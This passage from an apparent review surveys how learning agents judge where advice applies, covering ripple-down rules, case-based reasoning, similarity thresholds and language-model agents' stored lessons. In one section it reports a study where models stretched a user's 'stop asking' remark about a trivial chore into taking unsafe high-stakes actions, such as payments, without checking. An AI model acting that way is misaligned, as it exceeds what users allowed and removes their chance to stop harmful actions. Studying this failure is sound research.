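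Then the car meets an obstacle on its right only. Rule 1's condition fails, and the tree has no other rule to apply. The agent's own policy would speed up, but the adviser says "if the right sensor detects something, turn left". This rule becomes the false child of rule 1, an alternative for states where rule 1 does not apply.

| Rule | States that reach it | Condition | Recommendation | Cornerstone case |
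|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Left sensor detects something | Turn right | Left only, 2 m/s |
| 2 | Those that satisfy rule 1 | Right sensor detects something | Slow down | Left and right, 3 m/s |
| 3 | Those that fail rule 1 | Right sensor detects something | Turn left | Right only, 3 m/s |

Rules 2 and 3 have the same condition and recommend different actions, but they never conflict because their positions in the tree also determine when they apply. Rule 2 applies when both sensors detect something, and rule 3 when only the right one does. Of the 256 sensor patterns, 64 now lead to a right turn, 64 to slowing down and 64 to a left turn, while the other 64 have no advice. The adviser's three remarks cover 1,728 of the 2,304 states.

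Neither correction changes the first judgement. The cornerstone case of rule 1 reaches rule 2 but can't satisfy it, because the adviser built rule 2 from something absent in that case, so the car will still turn right there. Rule 3 could not have affected either of the first two judgements, whatever its condition, because a state that satisfies rule 1 never reaches rule 3. The agent therefore doesn't have to check the whole tree after each correction. Richards notes that in the pure form of the method, nobody ever deletes or edits a rule.

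### What the comparison leaves open

This protection covers only cornerstone cases, and the adviser may have silently approved of many other states. Perhaps the car once turned right with something at both sensors, where a corridor was about to widen, and the adviser did not object. Because the adviser agreed with the turn, no cornerstone case was stored, so rule 2 overrides that judgement without warning. In simulations by Kang and colleagues, the growing sets of rules got some earlier cases wrong again, though always at a rate well below their error rate on new cases.

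The adviser also still has to choose the condition. In the corridor, the comparison narrowed the choice to two features, a great help when 256 conjunctions fitted the original advice. But if the adviser had picked speed, the cornerstone case would still have been handled correctly, and the car would have slowed down for every obstacle on the left that it met at 3 metres per second, even with open space on its right. The adviser would then have had to wait for that mistake and correct it too.

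For rules 1 and 3, no earlier advice had led to the agent's intended action, so the adviser saw only the current state, with no other case to compare it to, and had to supply the condition unaided. Asking what separates two cases therefore helps correct over-application, where the case that the recommendation came from is available for contrast. With under-application, no rule applies and the adviser must again state a condition, though with a real case in view.

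Sometimes the list of differences is empty. For example, a wall that is dangerously close can give the car the same readings as one that is not. No rule can then separate the two states, but the adviser learns that the agent lacks the feature the condition depends on.

One benefit of a ripple-down tree is that each state ends with a single recommendation, and any exception the adviser adds takes precedence over the rule it corrects. Kuhlmann and colleagues' football rules, by contrast, seemed to cancel each other out at times.

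### Two interactions against 254

Bignold and colleagues tested the method on mountain car and on the driving task. In each, they compared an agent without an adviser, one that stored each recommendation under the exact state, and one that stored rules in a ripple-down tree. Both advised agents used probabilistic policy reuse.

The advisers were simulated users, programs that take the place of people. The one that gave rules had a complete tree of its own. Whenever one of its rules applied to the current state and recommended something other than what the agent intended, it could hand the rule over. The one that gave recommendations state by state never advised twice on the same state. For mountain car, the researchers also limited how much of the track each adviser knew about. These are the average numbers of interactions per experiment:

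| Task | What the adviser knew | State by state | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | The whole track | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain car | The left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain car | The lower half of the left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain car | The bottom of the valley | 45 | 3 |
| Driving | How to avoid collisions | 232 | 2 |

The two kinds of advice led to similar performance. In the driving task, both advised agents drove for longer and collected more reward than the unadvised agent, and they did not differ considerably from each other. On mountain car, the learning curves for rules and for single recommendations also looked alike at each level of knowledge. At the lowest level, both advised agents ended up worse than the unadvised agent, and Bignold and colleagues suspect that they followed their advice for too long.

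Each number in the last column is the number of rules in the simulated user's own tree, leaving out the one at the top. On mountain car, an adviser who knows the whole track needs one rule for moving right and one for moving left or standing still. An adviser who knows only part of the track needs a third rule to mark that part off. So the experiment shows that, on tasks that a few rules describe well, two or three rules can replace dozens or hundreds of single recommendations without loss. Bignold and colleagues chose mountain car partly because its best solution fits into very few rules. The experiment could not test whether a person would find those rules by comparing cases, because the simulated users had their rules from the start.

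The two driving advisers may not have given the same advice. According to its description, the state-by-state adviser gave advice when there was an obstacle on one side but not both, although the formula printed beside the description doesn't exclude both. The other adviser's first rule was to turn left if either of two sensors on the right detected something, so it sends the car left even when there are obstacles on both sides. This happens in 144 of the 256 sensor patterns, although many of them may never occur on the map. The mistake is the mirror image of the corridor mistake in the worked example, but this adviser's rule had no exception to correct it. The agent still did well, which suggests that it could tolerate rules this rough or that such states were rare.

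Bignold and colleagues did not measure how much time or thought either kind of advice takes, but they expect rules to take more of both. A rough calculation suggests that a hundredfold drop in interactions might not save the adviser any time. At half a second per key press, the default in the student trial, 254 recommendations take about two minutes. Pathologists who work with ripple-down rules typically need a minute or two per rule, so two rules would take two to four minutes. For the adviser who knows only the bottom of the valley, recommendations would take 23 seconds and rules at least three minutes. These figures are crude, because a laboratory report is more complicated than a car in a valley, and an adviser who gives single recommendations also has to keep watching between them.

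The experiments did not test Bignold and colleagues' other suggestion, that case-based reasoning could supply the condition.

### Rules written by pathologists

Better evidence that people can build such trees comes from laboratories. PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. The survey *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* dates PEIRS to 1991–1995. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. Before PEIRS, the laboratory could automate only very generic comments, for example when a result fell outside the normal range. A pathologist had to write or select anything more specific.

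PEIRS started routine work with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A pathologist checked its comments as part of the job, and so found the mistakes that the method needs. Kang and colleagues report that an expert added all the rules, with help from a programmer or knowledge engineer only for the initial design of the data. That is a strong result for a method meant to do without the interviewer. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not exchange cases with it.

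Some of the people behind PEIRS later founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the company's customers have built more than 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000, and the median time for a pathologist to add a rule is a minute or two. Pathologists built one set of 3,000 rules over eight years, spending about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours in total, or just under two minutes a rule. Richards reports that the time per rule does not increase as the set grows, even with thousands of rules, whereas in traditional systems each addition takes longer because it might disrupt another part of the system.

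*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains the speed by saying that a pathologist who wants to add a rule has already spotted the feature that calls for it and only needs to select it. This supports Compton and Jansen. It also means that the minute or two it takes to add a rule doesn't include the time spent reading the report and noticing the mistake. Pathologists have to read reports anyway, but someone training a car would have to set aside time to watch it.

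Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. The survey discloses that Paul Compton, who co-invented the method, owns a small share of the company, and several of the survey's figures come from the company's website. In all but one of the industrial uses the survey lists, the person who promoted the method had worked with it before.

None of these figures measures how often the comments were wrong. The closest figure is the share of reports that laboratories send out without a person checking them, which Beamtree (2023), a vendor of the RippleDown software, puts at 85.4% across 185 sets of rules. That share measures the pathologists' confidence in the comments, presumably based on experience, but laboratories could also send out wrong comments unchecked.

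The method learns only from mistakes that somebody notices, so unchecked reports are also a problem. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a program should detect when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. Richards describes a technique that records the feature values permissible for each conclusion and warns the pathologist when a new case falls outside them. This technique turned out to need extra knowledge, for instance to avoid checking a male patient's result for ovulation.

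The strongest argument for having people choose the conditions may come from outside medicine. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a decision tree and two other methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that all the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. This is probably because the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like, while the other methods had picked up statistical regularities of one area. A condition that only fits the cases seen so far can fail in the same way, and the problem is hard to detect until the program is run on different cases.

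Shiraz and Sammut also used the method for vehicle control, in a flight simulator. Richards explains that much of a pilot's knowledge is subconscious and can't be obtained through interviews. Shiraz and Sammut's system used four trees, one each for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle, and a learning program added and modified rules based on flight logs.

### When the same advice belongs in several branches

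The obvious objection to ripple-down rules is that the adviser may have to give the same advice several times. Suppose the adviser decides that the car should slow down whenever it exceeds 4 metres per second. In the tree above, the adviser has to add this rule as an exception to turning right, as an exception to turning left, and as an alternative for states with no advice. The adviser can make each addition only after seeing the car make the relevant mistake.

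The repetition gets worse when one case needs several independent conclusions. Richards describes a tree that identifies five animals with five rules. If the expert later wants it to report the type of animal as well, such as mammal or amphibian, each rule needs an exception that gives both answers, making ten rules in total. Laboratory reports often need more than one comment, and Kang and colleagues say that the developers of PEIRS chose its areas of work to limit this problem.

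Their solution is multiple-classification ripple-down rules, in which a rule can have any number of children, all of them exceptions. The program tests every rule at the first level, then every exception to each rule that held, and so on. The last rule to hold on each path gives a conclusion, so a case can receive several. To remove a wrong conclusion without replacing it, the expert adds a stopping rule, which is an exception with no conclusion. Richards' animal example needs eight rules in this form. The car's adviser could give the speed limit once, at the first level, and it would apply in every state.

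The drawback is that far more old cases can reach a new rule. A rule at the first level might capture any cornerstone case in the store, so the expert has to make it narrow enough to exclude all those with a different conclusion. Often no single feature will do that. The program therefore shows the expert one of these stored cases at a time. The expert picks a feature that separates it from the new case, the program sets aside every stored case that this feature excludes, and they repeat these steps until none is left.

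This could have been tedious, so Kang and colleagues simulated it on data from chess, tic-tac-toe and the thyroid cases of GARVAN-ES1. Their simulated experts chose features using rules that a learning program had derived from the same data. All the new rules went in near the top of the tree, where the most stored cases could reach them. Even so, the experts needed on average only two to four comparisons per rule in chess, two to six for the thyroid cases and three to five in tic-tac-toe. Choosing features at random took at most 19. The new version also made about as few errors as the old one, usually after fewer corrections. Kang and colleagues did no statistical tests, but Richards reports that studies of the method in use agree with the simulations, and that two or three comparisons are usually enough.

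Some repetition remains, because each path that leads to the same wrong conclusion needs its own exception, although Richards notes that in commercial versions the others can be added automatically once the expert has written the first. A learning agent has a more serious problem because its conclusions are actions. A laboratory report can carry two comments, but the car has to choose a single action at each step, and at 4.5 metres per second with an obstacle on its left it would now receive both "turn right" and "slow down". The adviser would have to add a stopping rule to settle which comes first, and so would enter the speed limit a second time. The flight simulator avoided this problem because a pilot can move all four controls at once.

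Many ripple-down systems have dropped the list of differences because, according to Richards, the lists became too long for experts to review. The car has nine features, so its list can have at most nine entries, but a PEIRS report could draw on up to 200 kinds of measurement, each with up to five results over time. Without the list, experts pick out the features of the current case that they think matter, and the program uses the cornerstone cases to check that the new rule isn't too broad. The laboratories' experience is therefore evidence mainly for this procedure, in which people state a condition with a real case in front of them and then see which old cases it would wrongly include.

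## Reusing advice in similar cases

A ripple-down system stores the case behind each rule so that a person can identify how a new case differs from it. Case-based reasoning also stores cases, but a program compares them, and it measures how much two cases differ without determining which difference matters. For example, if an adviser says "turn right" once without stating a condition, the agent stores the advice with the situation and turns right again whenever a new situation is similar enough.

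According to *CBR in Context* (Leake, 1996), case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the problems an agent meets tend to recur. When both assumptions hold, nobody has to extract rules from experts, a process Leake describes as laborious and unreliable. Experts who resist attempts to reduce their knowledge to rules are often happy to talk about cases they have handled. The collection of cases only has to cover problems that come up in practice, and users can add missing cases without a specialist's help.

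There is also a philosophical argument, which *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces to Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "chair" cannot be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. We can still define such a concept by listing its instances. If "a situation that calls for a right turn" is a concept of this sort, there may be no short condition to state, and examples may be the best anyone can offer.

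### The cycle and its hidden condition

Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The program picks out the relevant features of the new situation and finds the stored case or cases most like it.
2. **Reuse.** It applies the old solution, either as it stands or adapted to the differences.
3. **Revise.** It tries the solution out, or has a teacher evaluate it, and repairs it if it fails.
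4. **Retain.** It stores whatever seems useful for the future, as a new case or as a change to an old one.

The first step is a search that, as Aamodt and Plaza note, returns the cases that are "sufficiently similar" to the new one, given some threshold. This threshold acts as a condition because it divides all possible states into those where the agent will reuse the advice and those where it won't. The adviser has not stated a condition, but whoever chose the features, the similarity measure and the threshold has set one, usually for all the advice at once and before hearing any of it.

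Leake's opening example shows how easily a relevant difference between two cases can go unnoticed. A father reaches an intersection and asks his two-year-old son which way to go. The boy picks the direction they took the day before, explaining that he remembers buying a donut. Leake presents this as a very simple example of case-based reasoning. The intersection is the same as the day before, but whether the boy's answer is right depends on where his father wants to go today.

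### Seven sensors out of eight

Suppose the adviser told the simulated car to turn right when its left sensor detected something and the other seven detected nothing. Ignoring speed, the similarity of two states is the share of sensors that give the same reading in both. The car now enters a corridor, where the left and right sensors both detect a wall. Seven of the eight readings match the stored case, so the similarity is 0.875. If the threshold for reusing advice is 0.85, the car turns right, hits the wall and loses 100 points.

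A threshold of 0.9 would prevent the crash, but then the advice would apply only to the exact pattern in which the adviser gave it. A state that differs from the stored one only at a sensor behind the car also scores 0.875, and the advice still holds there. A state in which no sensor detects anything has the same score, but there the car would swerve needlessly. Since the state that leads to the crash scores 0.875 too, no threshold can apply the advice in the first of these states without also applying it in the other two.

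We can see how the errors grow by counting patterns. If the true condition is that the left sensor detects something and the right one does not, it holds in 64 of the 256 patterns.

| Sensors that may differ | Lowest similarity accepted | Patterns covered where the advice holds (of 64) | Patterns covered where it does not (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 22 | 15 |
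| 3 | 0.625 | 42 | 51 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 64 | 183 |

Once three sensors are allowed to differ, the car applies the advice wrongly in more patterns than it does correctly, and it still misses 22 patterns where the advice would help.

Weighting the sensors fixes this. If the left and right sensors have a weight of 7 each and the other six have a weight of 1 each, the total is 20. A state that differs from the stored case at all six unimportant sensors scores 14/20 = 0.70, while a state that differs only at the right sensor scores 13/20 = 0.65. A threshold of 0.70 therefore selects exactly the 64 correct patterns.

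But whoever chose those weights had to know that the advice depends only on the left and right sensors, and could have said so in one sentence. The weights also suit only this piece of advice, and "slow down" would need different ones. Aamodt and Plaza also assume in passing that the relevant features are known when they describe a doctor who is reminded of an earlier patient by important symptoms rather than by hair colour. They contrast "knowledge-poor" measures, which compare descriptions feature by feature, with "knowledge-intensive" ones, which use general knowledge of the subject to explain why two cases match. PROTOS, one of the systems they review, gives each feature its own importance for each category and asks the user to explain any feature it doesn't recognise. The adviser then has to answer questions again, as in systems that question the user to find the right case.

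Cases have one clear advantage over a single condition. The advising program's "or" rule for turning right, which no conjunction can express, needs only two stored cases, one for each sensor. With enough cases, the agent can also use a strict threshold, because it doesn't have to generalize as far from each one. However, someone has to give advice in every one of those cases.

### Following advice for a fixed time

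The designer can also set the reach of advice without comparing states at all. People rarely mean an instruction to last for a single step, so Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had their agent carry on following each piece of advice for a while. The name comes from an analogy with a push. Advice sets the agent moving in some direction, and "friction" eventually returns it to its own policy. In the program, friction comes down to a number of steps,

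*S* = Δ*t* × *U*,

where Δ*t* is how many seconds the designer wants advice to last and *U* is the number of steps per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with a value of Δ*t* between 2 and 8 seconds. At two steps per second, advice that lasts 2.5 seconds covers five steps. For the simulated car, five steps of "turn right" would make a turn of 25 degrees, which is probably nearer to what the adviser meant than a turn of 5.

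The agent stores the advice under the state in which the person spoke and under each state it passes through during those *S* steps, unless that state already has advice. It always follows the stored advice when it returns to one of these states, until new advice replaces it. The condition for applying the advice therefore depends on which states the agent happened to visit next. Krening and Feigh rejected choosing randomly between advice and the agent's own policy, as in probabilistic policy reuse, because they had found that people become frustrated when an agent seems to ignore them.

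They tested the method in a grid game in which the agent has to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak. With *S* set to five, the two instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps in every episode. That is impressively little advice, but each leg of the route was five steps long, so *S* matched the map exactly.

The method did less well in another test, where a simulated user had advice for every square but gave it on only 20% of steps. The agent that followed advice for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but later it earned less reward and took longer to finish. It had carried advice over to squares next to walls, stored it there, and kept walking into the walls. Krening and Feigh blame the simulated user, since a person who saw this would quickly say something. They are probably right, but this means the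 method needs somebody to keep watching, because the person marks where a piece of advice ends by giving the next one.

Krening and Feigh also had 24 people train two agents, one that used this method and one that learned from praise and criticism. Participants found the advice-following agent less frustrating and more intelligent, and it earned more reward from about the same number of remarks. But they gave directions to one agent and judgements to the other, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from making advice last.

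### Groups of similar states

A time limit doesn't help an agent recognise a similar situation that it reaches weeks later by another route. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) addresses this by sorting states into groups and storing each piece of advice under a group. One of its two tasks is cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The state consists of four continuous numbers, so the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

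They formed the groups with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that places *k* centres among the recorded states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps. They chose *k* with the elbow method, which plots the total squared distance between states and their centres for each value of *k*. Adding groups always reduces this distance, so the method picks the bend in the curve, after which more groups reduce it only slightly. In 50,000 recorded states, the bend came at three groups for cart-pole and at four for a simulated household robot that steers by a picture of the room.

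The bend shows where adding more groups stops making the states within each group much more alike. It doesn't show whether those states require the same action, because neither *k*-means nor the elbow method uses the advice. For example, two pictures of a room can be nearly identical even though the robot has a clear path in one and is about to hit a chair in the other.

The method still helped a little. With the "realistic" adviser from Bignold and colleagues' experiments, who was right about 95% of the time, the agent that reused advice learned cart-pole about 100 episodes sooner than the one that discarded it. On the robot task it was only slightly faster. The experiment was designed to give both agents about the same number of recommendations, so it does not show any saving of the adviser's time.

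Such coarse groups probably did no obvious harm because the reuse probability falls with each step, rather than with each episode as it did for Bignold and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues write that their agent remembers advice for only a few steps, and warn that an agent that kept advice for longer with so few groups might never settle on a good policy. In practice, their method is close to Krening and Feigh's, with the extra requirement that the agent stay in the same group.

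### Similarity learned from a teacher

Liang and Cruz wanted advice to last longer, so they needed a better measure of similarity. They first trained a teacher network to do the task. As it performed the task, they recorded the 16 most recent states and the teacher's action at each step. They then trained an encoder, a network that turns those 16 states into a vector (a list of numbers), together with a small network that predicted the teacher's action from the vector. After training, they discarded the small network and froze the encoder.

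The learning agent stores each piece of advice with the vector for its last 16 states. When the adviser is silent, it looks for advice to reuse as follows:

1. It computes the vector for its current history and finds the stored vectors whose cosine similarity to it exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
2. It takes the five most similar ones and combines their actions, by majority vote if the actions are separate options and by averaging if they are continuous quantities such as forces.
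3. It checks that the five agree. On cart-pole, at least three must recommend the same action. On continuous tasks, the mean distance between the actions must be below 0.5.
4. If they pass, it follows the result with a probability that falls over time.

Liang and Cruz tested two encoders, built on different networks for processing sequences (an LSTM and Mamba). Besides cart-pole, the tasks were an inverted pendulum, which is much the same problem with a continuous force, and a four-legged "Ant" that has to run forward, with a state of 105 numbers and an action of eight. In a harder version of Ant, the agent could not observe two of the body's velocities. The simulated user gave correct advice half the time and was otherwise silent. These are the average numbers of times each agent reused stored advice:

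| Task | Cosine threshold | Exact state | *k*-means (number of groups) | LSTM encoder | Mamba encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.95 | 18 | 6,032 (3) | 28,025 | 27,737 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.995 | 1 | 5,892 (4) | 16,553 | 17,813 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0 | 141,952 (2) | 119,721 | 127,132 |
| Ant, velocities hidden | 0.97 | 0 | 73,990 (4) | 63,288 | 99,505 |

The third column shows that exact matching does not work in continuous tasks. The other columns are harder to interpret because a method can reuse advice often but incorrectly. On Ant, for example, *k*-means reused advice the most, but it did so by sorting all the postures of a four-legged robot into just two groups.

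Rewards are better evidence. In results averaged over nine random seeds, the agents with encoders learned fastest early in training on cart-pole and both versions of Ant, and the benefit was especially large when the velocities were hidden. The encoder probably recovered some of the missing information about movement from a history of 16 states. On the inverted pendulum, the agents also started well, but their rewards later fell. Liang and Cruz suggest that the agents kept reusing unsuitable advice through averaging.

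Averaging can go wrong even when every piece of advice was right. Suppose that in three of the five retrieved cases, the advice was to push right with a force of 0.4, and in the other two it was to push left with the same force. The average is 0.08 to the right, so the agent barely pushes, although every adviser recommended a definite push. The disagreement is small enough to pass the consistency test.

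When Liang and Cruz lowered the threshold on Ant, the agent reused more advice and improved faster at first, but then failed to converge. Roughly suitable advice is better than an untrained agent's guess but worse than a trained agent's choice, so advice should be reused in a narrower range of situations as the agent learns. Results also depended on the consistency test. Tightening its limit from 0.5 to 0.3 cut reuse substantially. Liang and Cruz expect each new task to need its own search for suitable thresholds.

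An adviser would probably struggle to help with that search. A cosine threshold of 0.97 lets the agent reuse advice whenever two vectors are within about 14 degrees of each other, and 0.995 narrows this to about 6 degrees. Nobody can inspect an angle between two learned vectors the way they can read and correct a stated rule.

When the simulated user's accuracy fell to 90%, the encoder agents performed worse, much as the others did. Liang and Cruz ran this test on Ant, where the agent averages the advice instead of voting. If each piece of advice is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of all sets of five contain at least one wrong action, which shifts the average. Voting should protect better against occasional errors, because a majority of the five would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

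The biggest doubt concerns the source of the encoder's knowledge. It learned to give similar vectors to situations in which the teacher acts alike, and the situations in which a competent teacher would take an action are very nearly those in which advice to take it applies. The teacher's recordings are demonstrations, which Najar and Chetouani's definition of advice excludes, and the agents that used *k*-means or exact states had no such help. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the early improvement may come from this extra supervision. They also report that the more similar two vectors are, the less the teacher's actions tend to differ, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.99, but this mostly confirms that the training worked. An agent trained only to copy the recordings would have been a useful comparison. The method has so far succeeded where a program that could already perform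 the task was available, and a person who wanted to use it with a new robot would first have to find or train one.

### Lessons that language models look up

Agents built on language models face the same problem when they store lessons as sentences and retrieve some of them at the start of a new task. Many of these lessons come from the agent's own attempts rather than from an adviser, but the agent still has to find out where each one applies. Usually, the agent converts the task and each lesson into an embedding, a vector that a network computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors, and retrieves the lessons whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the task's.

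Requests with similar wording can describe different tasks. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18. An agent wrote the test as "greater than 18", and the correction was "greater than or equal to 18". If the next request is for people strictly above 18, the two requests look almost the same, but applying the stored correction introduces an error. Agents can also apply lessons to tasks that are very different from the original. *Live-Evo* (2026) records a case in which an agent applied detailed lessons from predicting sports results, including college football, to a political prediction about one person's behaviour.

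Stored lessons can still be worth having on balance. In one comparison in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), retrieved experience reduced the number of failed tasks from 62 to 47, correcting 17 failures and causing two new ones. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *ExpHarness*, which compares several memory methods on the same tasks. One method, ExpeL, raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematical word problems from 60% to 80% but cut its score on a programming test from 44% to 21%. They argue that a lesson can resemble a task without being useful for it. Their own system ranks lessons by both similarity and past usefulness, and it did worse in all five areas tested when it ranked them by similarity alone.

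Several recent systems also store a written condition for when advice applies. In Pu and colleagues' system, each record has one field that describes the situation, which the agent uses to find related records, and another that states what a task must require for the correction to apply. For the age query, the request has to include the boundary value. The agent discards records whose condition doesn't fit, ranks the rest and retrieves at most three, and a trained selector then picks one or none. Before storing a correction, the system runs it to check that it improves the result on the original task. Pu and colleagues found that applying even these checked corrections to unsuitable decisions could turn a gain into a loss, so confirming that a correction works on its original task does not establish when else it applies.

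In these systems, a language model usually writes the condition. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) has the model review a single attempt and write down when each lesson applies and when it does not. After one successful attempt, the model has seen no situation in which the lesson fails, so it must rely on general knowledge or guesswork to say when the lesson does not apply. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses more cautious prompts. The model summarises when to use a memory from the situations in which that memory helped, and may write down when to avoid it only if there is evidence that a key condition was missing.

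### Errors that better retrieval would not fix

When an agent with a memory fails, it may have retrieved the wrong records or misused the right ones. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) distinguishes these cases using human labels that show which past records contain the answer to each question. In a major retrieval miss, the system found nothing from the right family of tasks. In a minor one, it found records from the right family but none with the answer. The paper counts errors made after successful retrieval separately, but cautions that the memory system may have contributed to them by presenting the evidence badly.

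Retrieving a bad lesson measurably harms an agent's performance. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) selected tasks for which normal retrieval returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong, and ran the same tasks with and without that lesson, 60 times each. With the lesson, the agent made the error in question in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. Without it, the agent still made the error in 30% of runs and succeeded in 55%.

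*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026; not the Liang who built the encoder) removed retrieval from the experiment. Language models carried out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking. In a new session, the researchers loaded the model's memory of the chore directly and gave it a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where it should have checked before acting. They chose tasks to which the memory did not apply, so any rise in unsafe actions came from over-applying it rather than from a retrieval error.

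Some models received a note they had written after the chore, and others received the raw transcript. Without memory, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rates rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. With transcripts, they ranged from 10% to 60% across the two models. These figures measure how far the models stretch an instruction they are shown, not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

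A transcript stores the whole case, including the situation in which the advice was given, whereas a note stores a recommendation that may have lost its condition. Of 599 notes that were rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, but left out the chore this applied to. On tasks that involved a single decision, notes led to between 4 and 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts, which is good evidence for storing the whole case.

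But on tasks where the model had to apply a batch of decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts did at least as much damage as notes in three of the five models tested. Those models could see the original conversation, including the trivial chore that had prompted the user's remark, but still treated the remark as permission to act without checking. Liang and colleagues also could not reliably predict the unsafe actions from how broadly a note was worded, so reading an agent's stored notes would not be enough to find the dangerous ones.

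## Settling the condition in dialogue

A language model that applies a user's "stop asking" about a to-do file to a large payment has skipped the obvious step of asking how far the remark extends. In a dialogue, the agent can ask this, choose its next question based on the answer, and return to the advice later if a new case casts doubt on it. The adviser can return to it too. The *Mario* players received the same prompts whatever they said, and nobody followed up "jump on enemies" by asking about an enemy at the far edge of the screen. Ripple-down rules come closer to a dialogue, but the agent asks what separates two cases only after a mistake.

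### Eight questions about a right turn

The main argument for dialogue is that a few well-chosen questions can eliminate most of the candidate conditions. When the adviser told the simulated car to turn right, the left sensor detected something and the other seven did not, and 256 conjunctions were consistent with that advice. Suppose the agent shows the adviser the same scene with an object added at the rear sensor and asks whether it should still turn right. "Yes" rules out the 128 conjunctions that require the rear sensor to be clear, and "no" rules out the 128 that ignore it. A similar question about each of the other seven sensors halves the number of remaining conjunctions each time, so eight answers leave exactly one. Seven yes/no questions cannot always identify the right conjunction, because their answers can distinguish only 128 possibilities.

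Each of these questions proposes a possible counterexample to the advice, which is easier to judge than "when does this hold?" is to answer.

A printed form with eight pictures would work just as well, since none of the questions depends on an earlier answer. Choosing each question based on earlier answers saves questions when there are many features and few of them matter. With 1,000 yes/no features, changing them one at a time takes 1,000 questions. The agent could instead ask whether the advice still applies when all of them are changed at once. If it doesn't, the agent changes half of them, then half of whichever group contains a relevant feature, and so on, finding one relevant feature in ten more questions. If only two features matter, it needs at most 23 questions to find both and confirm that there isn't a third. With the car's eight sensors, the same procedure could take nine questions,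 one more than the form. With 1,000 features, the adviser would also have to judge scenes in which hundreds of features have changed, many of which could never occur.

A more serious weakness of halving is that it can only find a condition on the list of candidates. The program that advised Bignold and colleagues' car turned right if the left *or* the close left-front sensor detected something. Asked about the eight altered scenes, it would answer "no" only when the left sensor was clear. The agent would conclude that only the left sensor matters, and would withhold the advice in the 64 patterns where the close left-front sensor detects something and the left sensor doesn't. The answers would all be true, but none of the eight scenes happened to show one of those patterns.

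### Asking which stored case fits

Conversational case-based reasoning uses dialogue to improve the retrieval of stored cases. It suits users who can describe their problem only vaguely at first. The user gives a partial description, and the program responds with the most similar cases and a ranked list of questions. The user either accepts one of the cases or answers one of the questions. The program adds the answer to the description and searches again.

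The best question is the one that best separates the remaining cases. If eight cases are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that separates a single case from the other seven leaves an average of 6.25.

Gu and Aamodt (2006), in *Dialog Learning in Conversational CBR*, use a simpler way to order questions. Their program learns one weight for each feature from the whole collection of cases, assuming that important features distinguish cases best. It then puts the question about the unanswered feature with the highest weight at the top of its list. The weights don't change during the conversation, so a question can stay at the top even when all the remaining cases share the same answer to it.

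Gu and Aamodt added a way for the program to learn from successful conversations. It stores each conversation's questions, their order and the case the user finally accepted. In a new conversation, it looks for the most similar stored one, moves that conversation's questions up the list, and adds its accepted case to those on display if it isn't already there.

They tested this on 32 public datasets, using a program to simulate the user. In each conversation, the program took one case as the user's problem, revealed some of its features, and revealed one more in each round, favouring features with high weights. The conversation succeeded when the correct match appeared among the displayed cases, of which there were typically seven. On a first pass through the data, which began with no stored conversations, conversations averaged 8.10 rounds with learning and 8.25 without. On a second pass,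 which began with the conversations stored during the first, the average was 6.87 rounds with learning and 8.24 without.

The second pass repeated the same problems, which makes that 17% saving look better than it would on new ones. Gu and Aamodt acknowledge this bias and argue that the random order of questions partly compensates for it. They also left out every case whose nearest neighbour had a different solution, which excludes the situations in which similarity misleads. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a conversation reaches a suitable case when one exists.

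These questions are also limited to establishing which stored case fits the user's present problem. When somebody later brings a slightly different problem, the same similarity measure still determines whether the advice in that case applies.

### What a robot can ask its teacher

A question about the advice itself can change that reach. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three types of question that a robot can ask while a person teaches it a movement:

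- A label query asks for a verdict on something the robot does, as in "Can I pour cereal like this?"
- A demonstration query asks the teacher to perform the task from a starting point that the robot chooses. The answer is a demonstration, so it falls outside the definition of advice used here.
- A feature query asks about some aspect of the task in general, as in "Can I pour at different heights?"

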